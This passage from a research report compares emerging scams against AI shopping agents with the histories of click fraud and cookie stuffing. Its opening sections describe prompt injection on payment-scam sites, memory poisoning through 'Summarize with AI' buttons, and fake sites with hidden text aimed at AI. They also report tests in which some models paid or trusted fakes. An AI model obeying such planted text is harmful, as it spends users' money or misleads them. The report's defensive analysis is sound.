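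Zscaler linked the site to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. The account had ten projects, each leading to a similar website. The project names refer to things people might well ask an agent to handle, such as sneaker releases, restaurant bookings, visa applications and image downloads. Of all the payment scams in these reports, this one looks most like an organised campaign. The variety of themes would also be consistent with someone still testing which ones agents respond to.

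The three companies' findings overlap, so adding them up would count some sites twice. Unit 42 and Sewani both list the PayPal site, and Unit 42's running-shoe site is one of the ten that Zscaler connected to the fake licence. Together, the three reports describe six payment scams, not counting the other sites in that group. If Zscaler's link is right, at most five operators ran the six scams.

### Whether anyone has lost money

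A planted instruction is evidence that somebody tried to influence an agent, or at least wanted to see what would happen, but not that an agent obeyed. None of the three companies identifies a person whose agent paid.

Zscaler came closest to testing this. It built an agent that could browse and make payments, then sent it to the fake licence site with each of 26 models. The agent paid when it used any of four models: two of Meta's older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was involved, though Zscaler calls the results of its tests "measurable real-world impact". The agent also had no spending limit, whereas the best-known shopping products ask the user to approve each purchase.

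The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the licence. Zscaler suggests they came from earlier scams. Even a payment of the exact price would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the site showed the same offer to human developers.

Thefts could have happened without anyone noticing. Outsiders cannot see card payments to the scammer, and a bank would record a $3 licence as an ordinary purchase. But at that price, a scammer would need more than 3,300 payments to collect $10,000, and that many would probably lead to complaints to the payment company, even if most victims never noticed the charge.

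### The open trade in recommendations

Companies that want to steer an AI have much less need to hide. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft found that some companies were adding a second request, that the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant saves this request in its memory, the request can affect its answers weeks later. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

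Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions to treat the company as a preferred source in future, but the most aggressive ones put entire advertisements into the assistant's memory.

When a visitor clicks the button, the prompt reaches the assistant as though the visitor had typed it. Models give more weight to the user's words than to text on a web page, so this works in the company's favour.

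The method needs almost no skill. Microsoft traced the prompts to free tools, including a ready-made software package and website plugins. Their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A company that would never write a prompt injection can install one of these tools as it would any other marketing plugin, and may not regard the result as an attack.

The benefit to the companies is unknown. Microsoft gives no success rate or estimate of diverted sales, and it says that results vary between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. However, the count of 31 companies includes only those whose links turned up in email traffic, so it would miss a button on a website unless somebody emailed the link.

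Businesses can also pay to steer what AI recommends. In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV tested a paid generative engine optimization (GEO) system on a wristband that did not exist, and the system got AI to recommend it. No genuine customer could have reviewed the wristband, so the recommendation must have rested on fabricated material.

This is better evidence than a planted instruction on a web page, because it shows a service on sale and a result. But an invented product may be easier to promote than a real one, since nobody has published anything that contradicts the claims. A seller of ordinary wristbands would have to compete with years of reviews of other brands. The test also didn't measure how many shoppers would have bought the wristband, or what the system's regular customers gain from it.

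### Fake shops in AI answers

CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers are using AI to make convincing copies of real online stores, and that shopping agents often cannot tell the difference. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives the figures behind the story. By mid-November, the data company Spokeo had identified 65 fake stores that copied 60 brands, including Converse and L.L. Bean. Scammers can now build such a store in hours instead of days or weeks.

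The evidence that AI systems recommend these stores comes mainly from Podqi, a company that monitors intellectual property infringement. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands. In one answer, Perplexity recommended an imitation site for the clothing brand Stussy, describing it as the best place to find guaranteed authentic items.

Press reports give different figures for Podqi's results. Focal News reports that more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. No average of these rates can reach 18%, so the higher figure must be based on a broader definition. It may include dead links, or sites the chatbot used as sources without showing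 them to the shopper.

Landymore's figures are more useful for estimating the danger. Among the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) puts the total at 6,795 answers. If a third of them came from each chatbot, about one answer in 20 recommended a risky site.

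The rate for ordinary shopping is probably lower. The questions covered about 151 brands, and some types of question, such as asking for a brand's regional websites, produced more bad answers than others. Answers were also worse for smaller brands than for large ones. Podqi's definition of a risky site includes sellers of knockoffs, who may still send the buyer something.

All of this concerns advice to people, who then decide whether to buy. The evidence on how agents would spend money comes from tests. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports that nine models fell for an obviously fake offer in 37% of 6,156 simulated shopping trips, although Claude Opus never did.

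The owners of fake shops may not have done anything special to get into these answers. Chatbots search the web for shops, and a copied store with the right brand name in its address can turn up there without any text aimed at AI. If a chatbot then recommends the store, the scammer gets free advertising. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported in June that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers as well.

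Some scammers address the AI directly. Unit 42 found an imitation of a well-known betting site, with a footer telling AI systems that the site was the only trusted source. Zscaler found a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text claiming that the copy was the official site and should come first in search results.

Zscaler tested the DeBank copy on the same 26 models. When the models also had access to the real site, none accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the real site was missing but other sources were available, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake was the only page provided. A fake shop therefore has the best chance when the agent has no reliable record of the brand's real address, which may be why smaller brands did worse in Podqi's test.

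### The stage each attack has reached

Steering and payment theft have developed at very different speeds. The table shows where each stood on the five stages of industrialisation in early December 2026.

| Stage | Steering | Payment theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A payable event at scale | Reached: many sales follow an AI recommendation | Approaching: few agents can pay without asking |
| 2. First abuse for profit | Reached by October 2025 at the latest | Attempts found, but no known payment by a victim's agent |
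| 3. Tools or services on sale | Reached by March 2026 at the latest | No clear evidence |
| 4. Divided labour and large, repeatable income | Possible, but nobody has published the income | No evidence |
| 5. Structural defence or conviction | Filters, which do not change how sellers earn money | Approval of each purchase, already standard in the best-known products |

Steering had reached the third stage. Real companies were using it for commercial gain, and a business without technical skills could install a free tool or pay for a GEO system. The October 2025 date comes from the promotional instructions in Common Crawl, but abuse probably began earlier, since most of the archived pages had contained planted text of some kind for at least a year.

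The fourth stage is harder to judge. A GEO firm that serves many paying clients would already have divided labour and repeatable income, so steering may have industrialised without leaving a public record. To confirm this, a forecaster would need the firms' revenue or client numbers and a measure of how many sales they divert. Free tools make the income harder to estimate, because companies can use them without paying anyone.

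Payment theft was still between the first and second stages. Someone had built a group of at least ten sites to attract agents, and several models had paid in a test, so the attempts deserve to be taken seriously. Sewani suggests that the repeated wording on different sites points to organised tooling, which would put payment theft closer to the third stage. Copying explains the repetition at least as well, since much of the harmless text in Common Crawl also comes from a few templates.

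Thieves targeting shopping agents also face a built-in defence before they have made any known profit, which is unusual for payment theft. Click fraud and cookie stuffing exploited payments that went through automatically, whereas most shopping agents asked users for approval from the start. This defence will protect users only as long as companies keep asking them to approve each purchase.

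## Click fraud from hand clicking to botnets

Advertisers paid for each click and clicking was free, so anyone who stood to gain from running up an advertiser's bill had a reason to click. In little more than ten years, click fraud grew from people clicking by hand to criminals controlling millions of infected computers.

### How pay-per-click began

A few companies, including Yahoo, tried charging by the click in 1996, according to Safari Books Online's *Truth 7. Goto.com and the birth of PPC search*. GoTo.com, a search engine that let advertisers bid for places in its results, was the first to succeed widely. InternetNews' *And Now, a Pay-to-Play Search Directory* (1998) reported the launch on 24 February 1998, although InternetNews' *GoTo.com going in right direction* puts it in September 1997. The business was tiny at first, taking in $19,000 in the second quarter of 1998, but it took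 in $3.6 million in the same quarter of 1999.

From December 1998, GoTo also let other websites show its search results and paid them for the clicks. More than 80,000 sites had joined by mid-1999, according to InternetNews' *GoTo.com Claims 10,000 Advertisers*. This was an important step towards fraud because strangers could now make money from clicks.

Google started its pay-per-click programme later, in February 2002, according to Tuzhilin's *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*. In March 2003 it added AdSense, which paid website owners for clicks on Google advertisements on their pages, and almost any blogger could apply.

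### Two reasons to fake a click

One reason for click fraud is to use up a competitor's advertising budget. Tuzhilin gives the example of an accounting firm that bids up to $10 a click for searches on "tax return" and spends at most $100 a day. At $10 a click, a rival can use up the day's budget with ten clicks, and the firm's advertisement disappears. The rival's advertisement then moves up the page, and may also cost less because fewer companies are bidding.

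The other reason for click fraud is to collect a share of what the advertiser is charged. Publishers, who show advertisements on websites for a share of the revenue, can click on those advertisements themselves. Tuzhilin considered dishonest publishers a more serious problem for Google than dishonest advertisers, and traced most invalid clicking to small publishers who had signed up online.

Publisher fraud was also much better suited to organised crime. Draining an advertiser's budget helps only its competitors, and the benefit is limited to what they can sell. A dishonest publisher receives cash and can open as many websites as the advertising companies will accept.

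Both frauds are hard to police because nobody can tell from a click why someone made it. A person who clicks the same advertisement twice may be comparing prices. If a search engine publishes its rules for rejecting clicks, fraudsters can work around them, but if it keeps the rules secret, advertisers cannot check their bills. Google gave advertisers daily totals but would not tell them whether it had counted a particular click as valid.

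Search engines also earned money from every bad click they failed to reject. Until March 2005, Google charged advertisers for both clicks in a double-click, even though the second could hardly make anyone more likely to buy. Tuzhilin reported that ending the charge for the second click noticeably reduced Google's revenue, and he could not explain why the change had taken so long.

### How resale hid the money trail

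A search engine can show its advertisements on other companies' websites as well as its own, which is called syndication. A partner that receives the advertisements may pass them on to smaller websites, which is called subsyndication. When somebody clicks an advertisement on a smaller site, the advertiser pays the search engine, the search engine pays its partner, and the partner pays the smaller site.

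Pearce, Dave and colleagues report in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* that the search engine typically keeps 30% of the advertiser's payment and passes on 70%. The companies further down the chain negotiate their shares privately. If the partner also kept 30% of what it received, a 50-cent click would earn the search engine 15 cents, the partner 10.5 cents and the small website 24.5 cents.

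These arrangements had an honest purpose, since no search engine could easily manage hundreds of thousands of small websites itself. But the search engine paid only its direct partner, and often didn't know the small websites existed. A partner could mix fake clicks with genuine ones from other sites so that its traffic looked normal overall. Every company in the chain earned more when clicks increased, so none had much reason to ask where the clicks came from.

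Pearce and colleagues followed advertisements through chains of up to 13 web domains. They could see the route a click took, but not who paid whom. In their view, subsyndication makes large-scale click fraud possible.

### From hired clickers to software on sale

Nobody seems to have recorded the first profitable case of click fraud. Google launched its pay-per-click programme with three filters for bad clicks, so it evidently expected some abuse. It formed a dedicated team in 2003, soon after AdSense began, which suggests that click fraud had become a real problem by then. Tuzhilin's history of this period relies largely on staff recollections, and none of the team members he interviewed had worked on click fraud when the programme started.

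Early click fraud needed little skill. Publishers clicked on their own advertisements or hired low-paid workers to do it. Some joined "pay-to-click" schemes, whose members visited websites and clicked as instructed for a very small share of the proceeds.

Software made click fraud cheaper. *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A*, an April 2007 paper by Daswani and Stoppelman, names four clicking programs that anyone could buy online, including FakeZilla and Clickmaster. The programs sent their clicks through relay computers so that the clicks appeared to come from many places. Daswani and Stoppelman, who worked at Google, still considered this traffic identifiable. Sellers may have offered such programs for years before 2007, but the paper gives no starting date.

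Infected home computers were harder to recognise as sources of click fraud because each had its own internet address and an ordinary person using it. A criminal with a botnet could make so few clicks from each computer that no household stood out.

### Lane's Gifts v. Google

By then, advertisers had begun to sue. Lane's Gifts and Collectibles, a gift shop in Arkansas, and Caulfield Investigations, a private investigator in Florida, sued Google, Yahoo and several other companies for charging them for invalid clicks. *Green Lights For Google's Click Fraud Settlement* (Boulton, 2006) dates the suit to February 2005, while ClickZ's *Google to Settle Click Fraud Suit for $90M* dates it to April. Search Engine Watch's *Google Agrees To $90 Million Settlement In Class Action Lawsuit* (2006) reports that the case "came to light" in April, so the suit may have been filed in February and attracted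 little attention at first.

Google agreed to settle in March 2006 for up to $90 million. According to Boulton, $60 million was advertising credit and $30 million legal fees. Advertisers could spend the credit only on more Google advertising, so much of the money stayed with the company. They could claim for clicks going back to 2002, although Google normally required complaints within 60 days, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google close to click fraud settlement*.

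A judge approved the deal on 27 July 2006, despite more than 70 objections. Smaller companies complained that they lacked the resources to prove their losses, according to Associated Press' *Google settles 'click' fraud suit for $90 million* (2006). Yahoo reached a separate settlement in June 2006, offering refunds for fraudulent clicks since January 2004 and paying $4.95 million in legal fees, according to JURIST's *Yahoo! ‘click fraud’ settlement wins preliminary approval from federal judge* (2006).

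The $90 million was a negotiated limit on what Google would pay, so it doesn't measure the amount of click fraud. Tuzhilin examined Google's defences for the case and concluded that they were reasonable. But the evidence was indirect, such as the small number of extra bad clicks that each new filter caught, because Google had no measured error rate for its filters.

Later estimates of the share of fraudulent clicks vary widely. Pearce and colleagues cite up to 10%, while *What's Clicking What?*, by Miller, Pearce and colleagues, cites 22%. Tuzhilin regarded all such rates as guesswork because nobody can establish the intent behind every click.

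The lawsuit also did nothing to punish the people making the clicks. The defendants were the companies that had billed for them.

### Clickbot.A

In mid-May 2006, Swa Frantzen of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found the control panel of a new botnet, which the operator had not protected with a password. Just over 100 infected machines appeared to be connected. By mid-June, the security companies RSA and Panda Labs were reporting more than 100,000.

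Daswani and Stoppelman think the operator probably paid or bartered with another criminal to install Clickbot.A on computers that were already infected. Many of the machines' addresses were on blacklists for sending spam. If Daswani and Stoppelman are right, a new fraud could grow a thousandfold in a month because it reused computers infected for an older one.

The operator created websites that passed as small search engines, then applied by hand for accounts with many syndicators and referral programmes. The infected computers visited these sites and clicked on links, some of which led to paid advertisements. A central server had to approve each click and allowed no more than 20 in total from any one internet address, so the operator needed a steady supply of newly infected machines to keep earning.

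Daswani and Stoppelman estimated the most that the fraud could have cost through Google:

100,000 machines × 20 clicks × 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $50,000

The 0.1 is the share of clicks that led to a page with Google advertisements, the 0.5 is the chance that the bot then chose one, and the last figure is the price of a click. The actual chance and price were both lower, so the true amount was under $50,000. The operator would have received only part of it, after the syndicators took their shares. Google also marked the clicks as invalid once it recognised the pattern.

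The estimate leaves out whatever the operator earned from other advertising networks and from pornographic sites that paid for visitors. Even so, 50 cents per infected computer is very little. More clicks from each machine would have brought in more money but would also have made the fraud easier to detect.

Clickbot.A was probably a prototype. Its version numbers began with 0.00, some functions did not work, and a rival criminal could have taken it over fairly easily. By 2011, Miller and colleagues were studying more developed botnets. One, which they named Fiesta, made about three clicks a minute and sent them to a middleman service that dealt with the advertising companies. Another, called 7cy, imitated people by varying the pauses between clicks and browsing more during working hours and the evening.

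### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess was an established botnet before it turned to click fraud. In 2010 its main business was fake antivirus software, which warned people about infections that did not exist and charged to remove them. The botnet had infected an estimated 250,000 computers. In May 2011 its operators released a new version and began using the machines to commit click fraud and mine Bitcoin.

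Pearce and colleagues note that the change came just before a crackdown closed most fake antivirus schemes. The operators could send different software to the computers they already controlled, so they did not have to build a new botnet. They also kept infecting more computers, and the security company Symantec put the total at over 1.9 million by August 2013.

ZeroAccess had two ways of producing clicks. The simpler one opened web pages in a browser window hidden from the computer's owner and clicked on the advertisements. These visits never led to a purchase, because no person was looking at the page.

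The other method, which Pearce and colleagues named Serpent, used real people. When someone clicked an ordinary search result, it sent them to an advertiser's page on a related subject. Some people kept browsing without noticing, and a few bought something. Advertising networks could hardly tell these visitors from genuine customers.

Serpent may also have been an attempt to avoid smart pricing, under which a network pays less for clicks from websites whose visitors rarely buy. If so, it had limited success. Sellers with more Serpent traffic tended to have visitors who made more purchases, but sellers supplied by ZeroAccess still had purchase rates as low as a third of those in a random sample. Their clicks cost advertisers 10 to 30 cents each after the discount, so the sellers could still make money.

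Estimating the total was difficult. Pearce and colleagues had click records from a major advertising network covering 5 December 2013, when Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed the fraud. They looked for sellers of clicks whose traffic collapsed at that hour and whose visitors came largely from networks with infected computers. They found about 2,000 suspects, checked each by hand, and were confident about 54, which together had supplied more than 100,000 clicks a day.

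They then doubled this figure to allow for sellers they could not confirm, and multiplied it by five to cover other advertising networks, because only 367 of the 1,766 Serpent clicks they had traced passed through the network they were studying. That gave about a million fraudulent clicks a day, which at 10 cents each cost advertisers roughly $100,000 a day.

Only the first 100,000 clicks are well established. The doubling is a judgement, and the factor of five comes from a small sample that did not include the simpler clicking method. Pearce and colleagues call the result a "best guess", perhaps accurate to within a factor of ten. The security company Sophos made a similar estimate of up to $2.7 million a month, but both estimates are so rough that the agreement could be partly luck.

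It is also not known how much of the money reached the operators. Spread across 1.9 million machines, the estimate is about one click per machine every two days, or about five cents in losses per machine per day. Click fraud on this scale evidently depended on many computers each doing very little.

### DNSChanger and TDSS/TDL4

A court case provides better evidence of what criminals earned. From 2007 to October 2011, an Estonian group used malware called DNSChanger to alter the settings that direct a computer to websites. This let the group send people's searches to websites and advertisements of its choice. It infected more than four million computers in over 100 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Estonian Cybercriminal Sentenced For Infecting 4 Million Computers In 100 Countries* (2016).

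CIO's *Estonian man gets over 7 years in prison* describes how the group had companies that posed as publisher networks and signed agreements with advertising brokers. The brokers paid these companies for the visitors, so the proceeds looked like ordinary business income. SC Magazine's *Estonian man sentenced to 87 months for perpetrating click fraud scheme* reports that the group took in over $14 million, or about $3.50 per infected computer.

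Estonian police arrested six men, including the group's best-known member, Vladimir Tsastsin, according to Krebs on Security. In April 2016 a US court sentenced Tsastsin to 87 months in prison.

The botnet known as TDSS or TDL4 seems far larger in money terms. Chen, Kintis and colleagues, in *Financial Lower Bounds of Online Advertising Abuse*, estimate that it cost advertisers at least $346 million, or $340,000 a day. But they counted fake ad views, which made up nearly all of its activity, and assumed that it earned nothing from clicks, so TDSS/TDL4 is better evidence about fake audiences than about click fraud.

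The estimate starts with records from a large US internet provider, whose customers' infected computers looked up the botnet's servers about 1.2 billion times over 1,018 days. Chen and colleagues calculated that each lookup led to about 28 requests for instructions, nearly all of which returned at least five advertisements. That comes to more than 160 billion ad views, so the $346 million total works out to about $2 per thousand views.

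Chen and colleagues call this a lower bound because the provider's customers made up less than 15% of the botnet. But the calculation assumes that advertisers paid for every fake view, and the researchers acknowledge they could not tell how many the advertising companies had rejected. If advertisers paid for only 30% of the fake views, the loss from these computers would fall to about $104 million.

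The botnet's operators probably received much less than advertisers lost. Chen and colleagues put the criminals' share at 7%, or about $24 million, based on an advertising executive's opinion of how companies usually divide the money. By that estimate, TDSS/TDL4 earned less than twice as much as DNSChanger. Its servers cost at most an estimated $260,000 over four years, not counting the cost of infecting computers.

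| Botnet | Period covered | Infected computers | Estimated money | What the money figure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbot.A | May–June 2006 | Over 100,000 | Under $50,000 in total | Possible charges for clicks on Google's advertisements |
| DNSChanger | 2007–2011 | Over 4 million | Over $14 million in total | What the group collected |
| TDSS/TDL4 | 2011–2013 | Total unknown | $346 million in total | Advertisers' losses if they paid for every fake view |
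| ZeroAccess | Late 2013 | 1.9 million in August 2013 | $100,000 a day | Advertisers' losses from clicks, very roughly |

### When click fraud reached each stage

| Stage | Date | How firmly the date is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A payable event at scale | 1998–1999 | Well documented, though the market was still small |
| 2. First abuse for profit | Probably by 2003, and by 2006 at the latest | Poorly: no dated first case |
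| 3. Tools or services on sale | By April 2007 | Poorly: sales may have begun years earlier |
| 4. Divided labour and large, repeatable income | Between 2007 and 2011 | Fairly well for DNSChanger, but an earlier group may have escaped notice |
| 5. Structural defence or conviction | Price discounts by 2006; a long prison sentence in 2016 | Well for the sentence; the discounts began at an unknown date |

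The stages did not occur in order. Tuzhilin's report shows that by 2006 Google could already automatically reduce what advertisers paid for suspicious clicks. This was arguably a structural defence, because it changed how payment worked, but the largest known click fraud operations came later.

Click fraud took nine to thirteen years to industrialise, counting from GoTo's launch in 1998, or four to eight years counting from 2003, when AdSense opened a much larger market to small publishers. The second range is probably more useful for shopping agents, since it measures how long criminals took once there was enough money to attract them. In mid-1999 GoTo was earning at a rate of only about $14 million a year, roughly what the DNSChanger group collected in total, so the early market was too small to support a fraud of that size.

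## Cookie stuffing and stolen affiliate commissions

Click fraud brings the advertiser no customer, but in cookie stuffing the sale is real and the affiliate lies only about who referred it.

### One sale, two affiliates

Suppose a reviewer recommends $100 headphones and links to a shop that pays a 5% commission. The link contains the reviewer's affiliate ID, which identifies the reviewer's account. When a reader follows the link, the shop saves this ID in a cookie, a small record kept in the reader's browser. Later, the reader opens an unrelated web page where a cookie stuffer has hidden a link to the same shop. The browser loads that link in the background, and the shop replaces the reviewer's ID with the stuffer's. When the reader goes back and buys the headphones, the shop reads the cookie and pays the $5 commission to the stuffer instead of the reviewer.

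The shop uses last-click attribution, which gives the whole commission to the affiliate whose ID the shop saved most recently. This is the most common method in the industry, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026).

In this example the shop loses nothing, because it would have paid $5 to somebody anyway. If the reader had never seen the review, the shop would be the victim, because it would pay $5 for a sale it was going to make without help. The shop can't easily tell the two cases apart. The affiliate network, which handles contracts and payments between shops and affiliates, has little immediate reason to check. Edelman gives the example of Commission Junction, which charged merchants a fee of 30% on top of commissions, so it would earn $1.50 on the headphones whichever affiliate got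 the $5.

An advertiser who suspects click fraud can check whether the clicks lead to sales, but that check misses cookie stuffing when the customer does buy something. In Digiday's *WTF is cookie stuffing?* (2015), David Sendroff of the fraud-detection company Forensiq explains that the fraud is harder to catch because the advertiser has still made money. One warning sign is an affiliate whose visitors buy unusually rarely or unusually often. The purchase rate should be low for a stuffer who plants cookies in thousands of random browsers, and high for one who reaches people just before they pay. A high rate is weak evidence, though, because honest coupon sites also reach people just before they pay.

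### Shawn Hogan, Brian Dunning and eBay

The best-documented case involves eBay's two highest-earning affiliates, Shawn Hogan of Digital Point Solutions and Brian Dunning, who owned the company Kessler's Flying Circus with his brother.

Dunning gave away two small programs that people could add to their own websites. One showed where visitors to a MySpace profile were, and the other showed who was linking to a site. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reported in *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay* that both contained code that gave visitors an eBay cookie with his company's ID, even though they had not clicked on anything from eBay. eBay was so widely used at the time that some of those visitors were bound to buy something there soon afterwards.

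eBay paid Dunning's company about $5.2 million between May 2006 and June 2007. For sentencing, prosecutors and Dunning agreed that $200,000 to $400,000 of this came from the fraud, which is only 4% to 8%.

Hogan received a total of $28 million in commissions from eBay, which is best read as an upper limit on the amount obtained by fraud. Digiday describes Hogan as having helped to scam eBay out of the full sum, and Small Business Trends (2014) reports that eBay considered all of it unearned. If the fraudulent share had been as small as the one agreed for Dunning, it would come to between $1.1 million and $2.2 million, but nobody has shown that the two shares were similar.

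It is also unclear how long the fraud went unnoticed. Dunning admitted to a scheme that began around May 2006, and eBay and the FBI started investigating affiliates that same year, so they may have detected it within months. But Dunning later wrote that the commissions from cookie stuffing came in between 2002 and 2007. By that account, the fraud went unnoticed for about four years.

The courts took much longer. eBay sued in 2008, a grand jury indicted Dunning in June 2010, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud in April 2013. The charge carried up to 20 years in prison, according to *Laguna Niguel Man Pleads Guilty To Defrauding ebay* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Dunning received 15 months in 2014. Hogan, who also pleaded guilty, received five months and a $25,000 fine, according to MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud*.

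Hogan collected about three times as much in commissions as Dunning but served a third of the prison time. *Shawn Hogan*, a forum thread that reproduces a 2010 article on the indictments, puts the commissions at $15.5 million for Hogan and $5.3 million for Dunning between 2006 and June 2007. Dunning blames the way eBay ran its programme and communicated with affiliates, but also admits that he ignored many red flags.

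### How common cookie stuffing was

A court case is little evidence of how many other affiliates were doing the same thing. In *A Holiday “Top 10”*, Edelman and Brandi used software to search the web for dishonest affiliates, and listed the ten it found most often at each of two networks, Commission Junction and LinkShare. The list doesn't show how common such affiliates were.

In *Affiliate Crookies* (2015), Chachra, Savage and Voelker tried to measure how common cookie stuffing is. They built a browser extension that recorded affiliate cookies, then ran it on hundreds of thousands of web domains that they expected dishonest affiliates to use. Their software didn't click on anything, so any affiliate cookie it recorded had arrived without a real referral. They found relatively little stuffing, and most of it targeted large affiliate networks, especially Commission Junction and LinkShare,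 rather than programmes that merchants ran themselves. Stuffers who targeted merchants' own programmes used a wider range of tricks to avoid detection, presumably because those merchants watched more closely.

In *No Please, After You*, Snyder and Kanich used records of 2.3 billion web requests from a large American university, covering January and February 2014, to reconstruct how real users moved from page to page. They counted a visit to an affiliate link as fraudulent if the browser spent under two seconds on the referring page and under two seconds at the shop, and the referring site did not offer an encrypted connection. This rule matched their own judgement in 93.3% of cases. Most of the errors were suspicious visits classified as honest, so the rule probably undercounts fraud.

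The study covered 166 affiliate programmes, but nearly all the activity was on Amazon.

| Amazon's affiliate programme | Total | Classed as fraudulent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate accounts | 3,664 | 1,396 | 38.1% |
| Visits through affiliate links | 15,652 | 2,782 | 17.8% |
| Items put in a basket after such a visit | 955 | 174 | 18.2% |

The last row is the study's closest measure of stolen commissions. Amazon encrypted its checkout pages, so Snyder and Kanich could not see purchases and instead counted additions to the basket, including some by shoppers who never paid. Most of the 15,624 cases they recorded had nothing to do with affiliates, and 174 (about 1.1%) were fraudulent.

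In the first two rows, more than a third of the accounts were dishonest, but they produced less than a fifth of the visits because a few large, honest deal and review sites sent so many visitors. One fraudster can open many accounts, so the 1,396 accounts may belong to far fewer people.

Snyder and Kanich also looked for cases where a stuffer had displaced an honest affiliate within the previous 24 hours. They found none, which suggests that Amazon was bearing the cost and other affiliates were not. But if stuffers struck at random, there should have been about four such cases. About 5% of all baskets followed an honest referral, so roughly nine of the 174 shoppers should also have followed an honest link, and the stuffer should have come last in about half of those cases. The shortfall could be due to chance or to a gap in the data, since the researchers had to discard visits with no visible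 referring page, which would have included many links from encrypted sites.

### Browser extensions and the dispute over Honey

Someone who plants affiliate cookies on random pages earns a commission only if the visitors soon buy something. A shopping extension, a small program that people add to their browser, is already running when they reach the checkout, so it can be the last referrer in almost every sale.

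PayPal bought one such extension, Honey, for $4 billion in 2020. Honey looks for coupons at checkout and earns affiliate commissions. In December 2024, video makers and other online creators sued PayPal. They allege that when a shopper interacted with Honey's pop-up, Honey briefly opened a hidden tab and replaced the creator's affiliate ID with its own. They also allege that, until at least that month, Honey did this even when it had found no coupon and the shopper had only closed the pop-up.

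Their expert made two test purchases from Dell through the same creator's link. The creator received a commission on the first but nothing on the second, which was identical except that the expert used Honey.

Affiliate networks prohibit this under a rule called stand-down, which requires an extension to leave a sale alone if another affiliate's ID is already there. According to PPC Land, an investigator who publishes videos as MegaLag found that Honey decided whether to obey the rule based on the age of the shopper's account, their cashback points and whether their browser had visited an affiliate network's website. These checks would let Honey follow the rule for the people most likely to be testing it. If the finding is right, it is the most damaging part of the affair, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the last check.

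PayPal told Hello Partner (2026) that the code predated its acquisition of Honey, that it had only recently learned of the code and had switched it off, and that the code appeared to affect less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic. PayPal puts that traffic at billions of shopping trips a year, so the code could have affected up to a million trips per billion. MegaLag contends that Honey rebuilt the system in 2021, after PayPal took over. PayPal kept the rules on its own servers and could widen or narrow them at any time, so a percentage for one period may not hold for another.

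Three affiliate networks acted against Honey in January 2026. Rakuten Advertising removed it, Impact.com suspended its account, and Awin confirmed breaches of its policies and suspended payments. Honey offered to pay for Awin or an agreed third party to inspect the relevant code, according to SBC News (2026). By May, Honey was back on Rakuten with new stand-down software. The number of its partner shops fell from about 35,000 before the scandal to just over 28,000 in August 2026.

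Some shoppers would have abandoned their baskets without a coupon, and PayPal has a reasonable argument that Honey earned its commission on those sales. PayPal also argued that creators lost out because of last-click attribution, which it does not control. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the creators' complaint in November 2025, largely because it did not show that their contracts entitled them to the commissions, as Bloomberg Government's *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025) reports. The creators then presented contract terms and the test purchases, and on 22 June 2026 she let all their claims proceed. In her view, sales that depended on a coupon could affect damages but did not defeat the case.

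That decision does not establish that PayPal did anything wrong. *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), updated on 29 July 2026, reports that as of that date the case had not settled and the court had not certified a class. Judges disagree about whether overwriting an affiliate ID can count as computer fraud. A New York court rejected a computer fraud claim against another extension, RetailMeNot, because shoppers had installed it and chosen to use it during the purchase.

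Shoppers have had less success in court. The same California court dismissed a separate suit by British Honey users, who could not connect the remedy they sought to the losses they claimed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026). The users have appealed. Their difficulty is typical of this fraud because the buyer usually pays the same price whoever gets the commission.

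Extensions can also comply with rules against taking unearned commissions at very little cost. In 2025 Google barred extensions in its Chrome store from claiming commissions without giving the user some benefit. According to MegaLag, Honey then switched on cashback at nearly all its partner shops, often at rates between 0.1% and 1%. On the $100 headphones, the lowest rate would cost Honey 10 cents out of a $5 commission.

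### Who earns the commission when an agent buys

Little public evidence shows who earns the commission when an agent makes a purchase, and existing contracts are written for human shoppers. Under Amazon's contract, as quoted in the Honey case, an affiliate earns a commission when "a customer clicks through a Special Link". Dell pays for the last link a visitor uses. An agent that follows a reviewer's link probably counts as a visitor, but it is less clear that it counts as a customer.

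A recent ruling may help affiliates argue that an agent's click is its user's click. Rijo (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* that in September 2026 a US appeals court cancelled an injunction Amazon had won against Comet, the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity. The court reasoned that the user does the accessing. The dispute was about hacking law, but an affiliate could apply the same reasoning to clicks.

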